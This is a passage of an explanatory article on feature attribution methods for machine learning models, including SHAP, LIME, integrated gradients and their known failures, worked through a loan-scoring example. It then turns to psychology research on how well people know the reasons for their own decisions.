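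The applicant's short credit history therefore ranks first or last depending on whom the lender compares her with. If the aim is to tell an applicant what she could do, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that shares the things she cannot change. She can't lengthen her credit history quickly, so the comparison with another newcomer to credit would suit her best.

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP uses an average instead of a single baseline. The value of a set of known factors is the model's average score among people who share them. When factors are correlated, this can give an attribution to a factor the model ignores. Suppose a model uses debt but not postcode, and people in one postcode tend to have high debt. Learning an applicant's postcode then changes her expected score, so the postcode gets an attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi tested the averaging method on a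 model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten factors, and the other seven also got non-zero attributions.

Covert and colleagues nevertheless favour this kind of average, because they consider it the only way of removing factors that is consistent with the rules of probability. The average shows what information a factor carries about the score, while a fixed baseline shows how the model uses the factor. A refused applicant needs to know how the model used each factor, but a regulator looking for stand-ins for race might well want the postcode to appear even if the model doesn't use it. In practice, Kernel SHAP usually treats the factors as independent, which avoids giving credit to unused factors but can feed the model combinations that never occur.

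### Integrated gradients

All these methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. An analyst who can see inside a neural network can get information more quickly from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. One calculation gives this rate for every input.

Gradients alone can mislead, because a model's output may have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire output. Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients all along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

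IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For the loan model, this means raising all three factors together from 0 to 1, through odd intermediate points such as half a missed payment. When each factor equals α, the slope is 2 for M, 1 + 3α for D and 3α for H. The average slopes over the whole line are 2, 2.5 and 1.5, the same as the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that is 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method with certain desirable properties, or axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*,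 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and they offer four replacement sets of axioms.

This method is faster than the Shapley calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, however many inputs the model had. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs of the model for just one order of adding the pixels.

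The method needs some adaptation for text, because a network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The usual baseline is a list of zeros, and the analyst adds up the attributions for all the numbers in a word's embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The attributions showed that the network had sensibly learned to associate "total number" with numerical answers, but also that it took "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The points on the path between zero and a word's embedding do not correspond to any words, and the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) lists several variants designed to follow a more suitable path.

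### Where the rankings part ways

| Method | M | D | H | Ranking | Runs of the model for n factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one factor to a clean record | 2 | 1 | 0 | M, D, H | n + 1 |
| Remove one factor (occlusion) | 2 | 4 | 3 | D, H, M | n + 1 |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | D, M, H | 2ⁿ, or a sample |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | D, M, H | 2ⁿ, or a sample |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | D, M, H | usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |

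Every method gives the missed payment 2 points, because its effect does not depend on the other factors. The methods differ only in how they assign the three points that debt and history produce together. Adding factors to a clean record gives those points to neither, occlusion gives all three to each, and the other methods split them between the two.

Covert and colleagues show that the first four methods in the table are all the same regression with different weights. Occlusion counts only the applicant and the people who differ from her in one factor, and adding factors counts only the clean record and the records that differ from it in one factor. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value from game theory, which matches the Shapley value here only because no more than two factors interact. If the three extra points required all three factors, each factor would get one point from the Shapley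 calculation and 0.75 from the equal-weight fit.

### The score and the refusal

The lender refused the loan because the applicant had both high debt (D) and a short history (H), which none of these numbers shows. Applicants without high debt score at most 2, and those without a short history score at most 3, so the lender approves them in either case. Applicants with high debt and a short history score at least 4 whether or not they have a missed payment (M), so **M never changes the decision**.

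Yet M comes first in one of the three rankings and second in another. Occlusion ranks it last but still gives it two points. An applicant who read "high debt, missed payment, short history" might spend a year building a perfect payment record, reapply and be refused again. LIME with equal weights and a limit of two factors would do worse. It would keep high debt and the missed payment and drop the short history, but an applicant with only those two problems scores 3 and gets the loan.

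The arithmetic is right in every case, and the missed payment does add two points to the score. But explaining a score is a different task from explaining a decision, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue.

One remedy is to calculate the Shapley values of the decision itself, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. This gives 0.5 each to D and H and zero to M, which correctly removes the missed payment but still doesn't show whether fixing one problem would be enough. Integrated gradients can't be used on the decision itself, because it jumps from approval to refusal at a single point on the line and is flat everywhere else, so the gradients are zero. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that even an ordinary logistic regression has three outputs to choose from: the log-odds, the probability and the final yes or no.

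Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same gap with real applicants. Using data on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, they trained a model to predict default and simulated a system that refused anyone with a predicted risk above 23%. They then used SHAP to explain the decisions rather than the predicted risks. For each of four refused loans, SHAP ranked the loan amount first. One of these applicants had asked for $28,000 and would have been approved if that had been reduced to the average. Any of five other sets of changes would also have led to approval, each combining a higher income with at least one other improvement, such as a longer credit history. SHAP's ranking didn't show that reducing the loan amount would be enough by itself, or that there were alternatives.

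In the one-line loan model, a useful explanation is that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had less debt or a longer credit history.

### Applying the methods to language models

A language model produces text, so there is no ready-made score to divide among the inputs. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe the usual solution, which is to choose a piece of output and explain its log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it). They gave a model a prompt saying that Dave is a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and used Shapley values to explain why it might list golf, hiking and cooking as his interests. The city had the largest effect on golf, raising its log-probability by 1.08. The words "Dave" and "His" in the prompt made golf more likely and cooking less likely.

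The analyst also has to decide what counts as a factor. Deleting "Palm" from "Palm Coast" would leave a city that does not exist, and the model's response to nonsense may be poor evidence of how it handles normal text. Miglani and colleagues therefore treat a whole phrase as one factor and replace it with something of the same kind, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". They also suggest changing linked details together, because replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" but keeping "His" would also produce an odd sentence.

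For long documents, sentences make better factors than words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a method close to LIME to find which sentences in a document led a model to write a particular statement. The method deletes random sets of sentences, records how probable the original statement remains, and fits a weighted sum with few non-zero weights. Every set is equally likely, as in the equal-weight fit for the loan. In one 98-sentence example, 32 altered copies were enough, fewer than occlusion would have needed, because only two sentences mattered much and their effects added up. The method also identified malicious instructions hidden in documents as the most influential sentence in more than 95% of cases.

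Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output, but, as *llmSHAP* (2025) notes, developers usually make language models choose their words partly at random. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original response fixed and measuring only its probability. This requires access to the probabilities, and many commercial systems return only text. For those systems, a method has to convert differences between texts into numbers, which *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) names as one of the two main challenges, along with long inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that attribution for large language models is still largely an open problem.

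The choice of which output to explain also matters for language models, because each word a model writes depends on its own earlier words as well as the prompt. Suppose a model writes "The applicant has high debt and a short credit history, so the loan is refused." An attribution for the word "refused" may give most of the weight to the first half of that sentence and very little to the application form. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) accepts this as a correct account of how the model chose that word, but calls it a fallacy to treat it as an account of how the prompt affected the response. An applicant who wants to know what in her form led to the refusal needs an attribution for the whole response, with only the form's contents as factors.

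## How reliable are these computed rankings?

Anyone can check a ranking for the one-line loan model against the arithmetic, but this isn't possible for a large neural network, so researchers look for indirect signs of error. Two methods may contradict each other, or a ranking may change when it should stay the same or stay the same when it should change.

### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They minded when the methods named different top factors, ordered them differently or disagreed about whether a factor counted for or against an outcome, but not when only the numbers differed, because LIME and SHAP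 measure different things. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, they compared the top 11 words from each method. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of those words held the same position on both lists. For a neural network that predicts COMPAS risk scores from seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs produced rankings that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. Agreement was much better when the factors were large regions of a photograph, where LIME and Kernel SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions.

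Two methods can disagree and both be correct, so these figures are not error rates. The plain gradient and integrated gradients disagreed strongly even for logistic regression, a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read. If an applicant's income equals the baseline, for example, integrated gradients give income a score of zero however heavily the model weighs it, while the gradient still reflects that weight.

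When explanations disagree, an analyst still has to pick one, and the choice seems fairly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations and will tend to discard those that reveal something unexpected about the model. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, only two proposed measuring which explanation was more accurate.

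*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. Analysts then have less need to choose between conflicting rankings, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

### Rankings that change with retraining

A single method can also give different answers if the lender retrains its model. Training involves random choices, so retraining on the same data produces a slightly different model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their main example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. American lenders must tell refused applicants why they were refused, so the reasons they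 give could depend on random choices made in training.

Caraker and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this while still ranking every factor of each model faithfully. Suppose one seed gives a model that relies more on income, and another gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, so the only solution is to declare a tie. The problem is worse for some kinds of model, such as gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another. The factor that the first tree uses absorbs much of the information the two factors share. In the idealised case, its attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them, or about 2.8 times when ρ is 0.8.

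Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and ranks interchangeable factors as tied. This average is useful to a researcher who wants to know what predicts default, but less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models refused her. If that model relied on income, a faithful explanation should name income. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, so the instability comes from differences between the models.

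### Heatmaps that survive the loss of the model

For images, attribution methods usually produce a heatmap that highlights the pixels behind a classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these heatmaps depend on what the model has learned. They took a trained image network and replaced its parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Randomizing every layer erased everything the network had learned, so its heatmap for a bird classification should have changed completely.

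Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap throughout. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions soon bore no relation to the originals, but the outline of the bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input image. Adebayo and colleagues got similar results when they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures that look much like some of the heatmaps.

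*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. Its experiments use images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, with heatmaps that highlighted the object each model needed. In a photograph with one object, a good heatmap and an edge detector may look alike because there is little else to highlight. The original result is still a good reason not to judge heatmaps by eye. But passing the test proves little, since a method that turned the model's parameters into meaningless noise would also pass.

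### An impossibility theorem

The most general negative result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2024. It covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. This is the efficiency property of Shapley values under another name.
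- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor, then each factor gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. A small example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, higher scores are better, and the baseline is someone who earns £20,000. The applicant earns £50,000. Completeness requires that income's attribution equal the difference between their two scores. Here are four possible models:

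| Model | Score at £20,000 | at £45,000 | at £50,000 | at £55,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Income has the same attribution under models A, B and C, but a higher income would help the applicant under A, hurt her under B and make no difference under C. Models A and D behave identically for incomes around £50,000, yet income's attribution is 4 points under one and zero under the other.

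The proof generalises this. We can choose any behaviour for the model near the applicant, which fixes her score, and then change its behaviour far from her. This changes the average score over the baseline, so we can give the attribution any value. Two models, one whose score rises near the applicant and one whose score falls, can therefore have the same attribution, and nobody who sees only the attribution can tell them apart. The same is true when the model uses many factors, because linearity allows the same construction for any one of them.

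Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to choose between two such behaviours. Its sensitivity and specificity are its chances of being right about each behaviour, in the worst case. They prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½. The theorem needs the factor to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline to lie outside the range in question. It also needs a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes ordinary neural networks.

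### What the theorem leaves open

Every attribution in the table is correct, since income accounts for the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The theorem concerns people who use that figure to predict what a change in income would do. It doesn't apply if they know the model is linear. For very small changes, the gradient correctly predicts the effect, but SHAP and integrated gradients may not.

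The theorem also describes a worst case, and models like B might be rare in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one factor at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method beat guessing on images.

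The direction test is harsher on SHAP than it needs to be, because it takes a high attribution as a sign that raising the factor will raise the output. If a linear model favours high incomes, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative attribution for income. Under the test, this counts as a prediction that earning less would raise her score. A user who also checked whether her income was above or below average would get the direction right. This may be why integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each factor's minimum, since nobody can be below that. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that published studies do interpret attributions this way, so the experiment is a fair test of common practice.

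They advise deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing a factor by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. According to their formula, five runs at random values detect such an effect at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of factors that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten factors. If a refused applicant has only one or two realistic options, testing them directly on the model takes few runs and gives her an answer that no attribution guarantees.

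Another way to avoid the theorem is to give up one or both of the properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property, because its scores have meaning only relative to one another. The theorem doesn't apply to such methods, but they may still be inaccurate.

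### The argument over Shapley values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a duplicate factor can change the ranking. Suppose two factors together add 6 points to the expected score but neither adds anything alone, so each gets 3. The analyst then adds a third factor that always equals the second. If SHAP averages over people who share the known factors, the first factor's share rises to 4 and the duplicates get 1 each, although every prediction stays the same. In a discrimination audit, the second factor could be a protected trait and the third a stand-in for it. Including the stand-in would then reduce the trait's apparent influence by two thirds.

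Treating factors as independent avoids this, but the explanation then depends partly on how the model handles combinations of factors that never occur. A model's owner can also make such tools return a harmless-looking list.

Kumar and colleagues also warn against treating a positive score as advice to increase that input. Suppose a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)² and x is 1, which gives the maximum output of 2. If x normally follows a standard bell curve centered on zero, the average output is 0, so x gets an attribution of +2, even though any change to x would lower the output.

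Another objection is that an irrelevant factor can outrank a relevant one, as in Marques-Silva and Huang's four-factor example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends this objection to functions with any number of yes-or-no factors, but leaves open how common the problem is. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also checked how well the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values on six small datasets. SHAP's ranking matched the exact ranking completely in only 113 of 3,200 cases, though about 70% of cases had no more than eight pairs of factors in the wrong order. These pairs include factors with almost equal values, whose order matters less.

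The simplest counterexample, in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva's *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), has only two factors:

| | Factor 2 absent | Factor 2 present |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor 1 absent** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Factor 1 present** | 1 | 1 |

For someone with both factors, factor 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, yet SHAP scores factor 1 at 0 and factor 2 at 0.25. The average of all four outputs is 0.75. Learning about factor 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but learning about it after factor 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes average to 0.

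Choosing a specific baseline to fit the question, as defenders of Shapley values usually recommend, does not always remove the problem. If this person wants to know why her output is lower than that of someone with only factor 2, the comparison correctly gives factor 1 the whole difference of −0.5. But if the baseline is someone with neither factor, factor 1 gets 0.5 and factor 2 gets 1.

Reporting the interaction works better here. Compared with someone who has neither factor, factor 1 alone adds 1.5 and factor 2 alone adds 2. Having both subtracts 2 from their sum, for a total of 1.5, so factor 2 adds nothing once factor 1 is present. Explanations that report interactions can get long, though, because ten factors have 45 pairs.

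The critics have also proposed repairs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that Shapley's way of sharing is sound but the quantity being shared out, the average output, is the wrong one. If the quantity shared out is instead 1 when a set of factors guarantees the output and 0 when it does not, factor 1 in the table gets 1 and factor 2 gets 0. Such scores can be slow to compute, for the same reason that sufficient reasons are hard to find. Létoffé and colleagues also propose a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the faults with almost no loss of speed.

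### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by building cases in which they know the right attribution. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with small hand-made models whose behaviour is known. As in a software unit test, a method passes if it recovers the correct attributions. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses artificial tables of data with linear rules, nonlinear rules with few relevant factors, or rules in which factors interact. Among other things, it measures how much of the attribution lands on factors that are pure noise. The new method it proposes did best on that measure in every artificial test, though the same researchers designed both the method and the tests.

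Even when a test has known correct answers, those answers depend on how "correct" is defined. *XAI-Units* calculates its correct attributions relative to a baseline, usually zero, so a method that uses a different baseline can fail the test without making a mistake. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) adds that "ground truth" can mean either the real relationships in the data or the factors the model actually uses. These differ when a model has learned a spurious shortcut, and a method that faithfully reports the shortcut would fail a test based on the real relationships. The framework uses artificial data because removing a factor from a real record can create a record unlike any the model has seen.

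### Attribution for large language models

Recent work on language models mostly shows that some ranking methods are better than others, which is easier than showing that a ranking is accurate. Each word a model writes depends on its own earlier words, so *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence from the prompt through the intermediate text to the final answer. The researchers altered the parts of the prompt that each method ranked highly and measured the effect on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with about 8 billion parameters. Tracing the influence beat the direct approach, which skips the intermediate text, in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average.

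One weakness of these tests is that a prompt with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effects of changes within a stated margin, and the changes must be of a kind the model has learned to handle. The second condition is hard to meet once a model has been trained, so a developer would have to plan for it during training.

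Results are weaker still for a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 such features with the measured effects of adjusting each feature directly. SHAP's estimates of importance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with those effects. The estimates were not significantly related to the direction of the effects, so SHAP did not reliably show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

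*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a checklist of what analysts should publish with any attribution, such as the baseline, the number of samples and the method's known failures.

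## How well do people know the reasons for their own decisions?

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton doubts that people's explanations of their own decisions are worth much. In an interview with *Wired* in December 2018, he gave the example of hiring. Employers rely partly on gut feelings that they cannot describe, he argued, and if you ask them to explain a decision, "you are forcing them to make up a story". If he is right, a bank that distrusts computed rankings and goes back to employing loan officers would not learn much by asking them for their reasons.

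Hinton was arguing that regulators should not require AI systems to explain themselves. The comparison with people also matters when judging a ranked list of factors, because a list that falls far short of a perfect explanation may still compare well with a loan officer's. Psychologists have been checking people's stated reasons for more than fifty years, and the results depend heavily on the kind of factor involved.

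### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers are used to looking at everything before choosing. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

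Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, rather than consulting any record of how they decided. For example, people would cite a stocking's knit as a reason for liking it, but not its place on a table, because only the knit seems plausible. If this is right, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same reasons as the person who made the decision.

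Nisbett tested this prediction with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor and then rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five things, including whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how much each of these had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them. The results are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

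| Rating | Participants' reports compared with real effects | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants reported very accurately what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but observers guessed just as accurately, at 0.98. Most people in a culture share a theory of what makes someone seem intelligent, and here the theory was correct. For the other three ratings, both groups relied on a similar theory that was wrong. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a person's report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

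### What the critics say

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Some shoppers may also have suspected that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking silly.

Another problem is that the experiments measure effects on groups, while each participant was explaining a single answer. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, memorising such pairs doubled the frequency of target answers like "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But at those rates, about half the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway, so their explanations may have been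 entirely correct.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. It also criticises the comparison with observers. If a friend can guess that you took a flight because it was cheap, that doesn't mean you were guessing too. Psychologists who reanalysed the job-applicant data in 1978 reported clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

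Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) distinguishes a decision process from its psychological causes, and argues that introspection should be judged on the process alone. On this view, a shopper who doesn't notice that position affected her choice may still be right about what went through her mind. This may defend introspection, but it is little help to someone who wants an explanation of a decision. A job applicant who was rejected because her file was at the bottom of the pile wants to know that its position affected the decision.

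### Defending a choice one did not make

In the stocking experiment, people missed a real cause of their choice. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) showed that people will also give reasons for a choice they never made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive face. In some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, gave participants the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they preferred the face they had been given. The researchers call this choice blindness.

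According to the British Psychological Society, participants' explanations of swapped choices did not differ from their explanations of real choices in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Anyone judging the explanations by how convincing they sounded would have accepted both kinds. Later interviews suggested that participants had not simply been too embarrassed to mention the swap.

People often miss a switch even between very different options, so the effect probably doesn't occur only because they had no real preference between two roughly equally attractive faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) tested this with jams and teas. Shoppers chose between two samples, and the researchers switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tasted or smelled their choice again and explained it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and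 no more than half even when the options were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Choice blindness experiments show that people can give a fluent, sincere explanation that has nothing to do with how they decided. The experiments do not measure how often this happens when nobody has secretly switched the person's choice. To find that out, researchers need to know what drove ordinary decisions and compare it with the reasons people give.

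### Policy capturing

The standard method is called policy capturing. A researcher asks a loan officer to rate many applications and fits a weighted sum of the factors to her ratings, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Gemini's ratings of software developers. To turn the weights into percentages, the researcher can take the difference in rating between each factor's best and worst levels and divide it by the sum of these differences. If the best income is worth 6 points more than the worst, the best debt level 3 points more and the best credit history 1 point more, the revealed weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. The researcher then asks the officer to divide 100% among the same three factors. If she answers 40%, 40% and 20%, she has named the right factors but exaggerated the smaller ones.

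Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971. Many of the participants were professionals, such as clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality tests and stockbrokers assessing shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor. Every study that allowed a comparison had found "serious discrepancies" between the weights people said they gave to each factor and the weights inferred from their decisions.

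Nisbett and Wilson read the same literature and were struck that almost every study found at least some correspondence between people's stated and actual reasons. They attributed this to training. A stockbroker who has learned how to weigh growth against earnings can recite the rule without observing her own thinking, and might describe a colleague's decisions just as accurately. Whether she is reciting a rule or observing her own thinking may not matter much to a client, because the rule is a good explanation as long as she follows it.

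Professionals do not always follow the rules they are supposed to apply. In England, magistrates decide whether a defendant gets bail or waits in custody for trial. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared two models of real bail decisions in two courts. The more complex model followed the principles of due process, which say that magistrates should weigh all the relevant information. A simple rule based on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided predicted the outcomes better. Dhami called this "passing the buck". The earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, so the magistrates were not indirectly taking the proper considerations into account by following them.

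Dhami also gave hypothetical cases to individual magistrates. According to Dhami's thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, a simple rule that uses little of the available information again fitted their decisions better than a weighted sum did. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* describes a test of more than 80 magistrates from 44 courts. They received 27 cases, plus copies of seven of them with only the defendant's name changed. Only about a third of the magistrates made the same decision every time a case was repeated, yet they were highly confident in their decisions. Even an honest list of reasons cannot fully explain such inconsistent decisions, because nothing relevant differed between the copies.

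Burglars seem to have known fairly well how they made their own judgments. In *Simply criminal*, they judged whether houses were occupied, and a simple rule again predicted their judgments better than a weighted sum did. The most important factor was whether there was a vehicle outside, and most burglars correctly identified the most important factor in their own judgments. Their answers to an open question matched the policies inferred from their judgments better than their ratings of each factor did.

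### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test so far, and the most favourable to human self-knowledge. Its five studies included 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. A third study used real films, described by ratings of qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared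 about each attribute, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely".

The researchers calculated, for each person, the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine revealed weights. The averages were high for homes and moderate for films:

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Only those who used more than one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
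| Only each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The second row matters because people who relied on a single attribute had only to name it to get a perfect score. Around half of those choosing homes relied on one attribute, compared with only 15% of those choosing films. Leaving these people out lowers the averages only a little.

The third row comes closest to testing whether people can rank their main reasons. A person might score well on all nine attributes by knowing which six she had ignored, without knowing how the other three compared. For homes, people mostly knew how those three compared. For films, a correlation of 0.42 suggests that many people put their top three reasons in the wrong order, though a measure based on three numbers per person is noisy.

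Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test. They paired each observer with someone from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw all 100 of the person's choices and then estimated the person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The people who had made the choices were more accurate, even though they got no such bonus. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32.

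This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that an observer cannot work out from the choices themselves. That knowledge might come from memories of earlier house hunts, or from a theory about one's own tastes, rather than from introspection. Morris and colleagues think these sources are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person. They accept that their data cannot settle the question.

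The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32.

People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues asked about three common shortcuts: relying on one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported which of these they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

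People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the measured traits predicted it, including reasoning ability and how introspective people considered themselves. So a listener has no obvious way to tell whose reasons to trust.

### Why earlier studies found less insight

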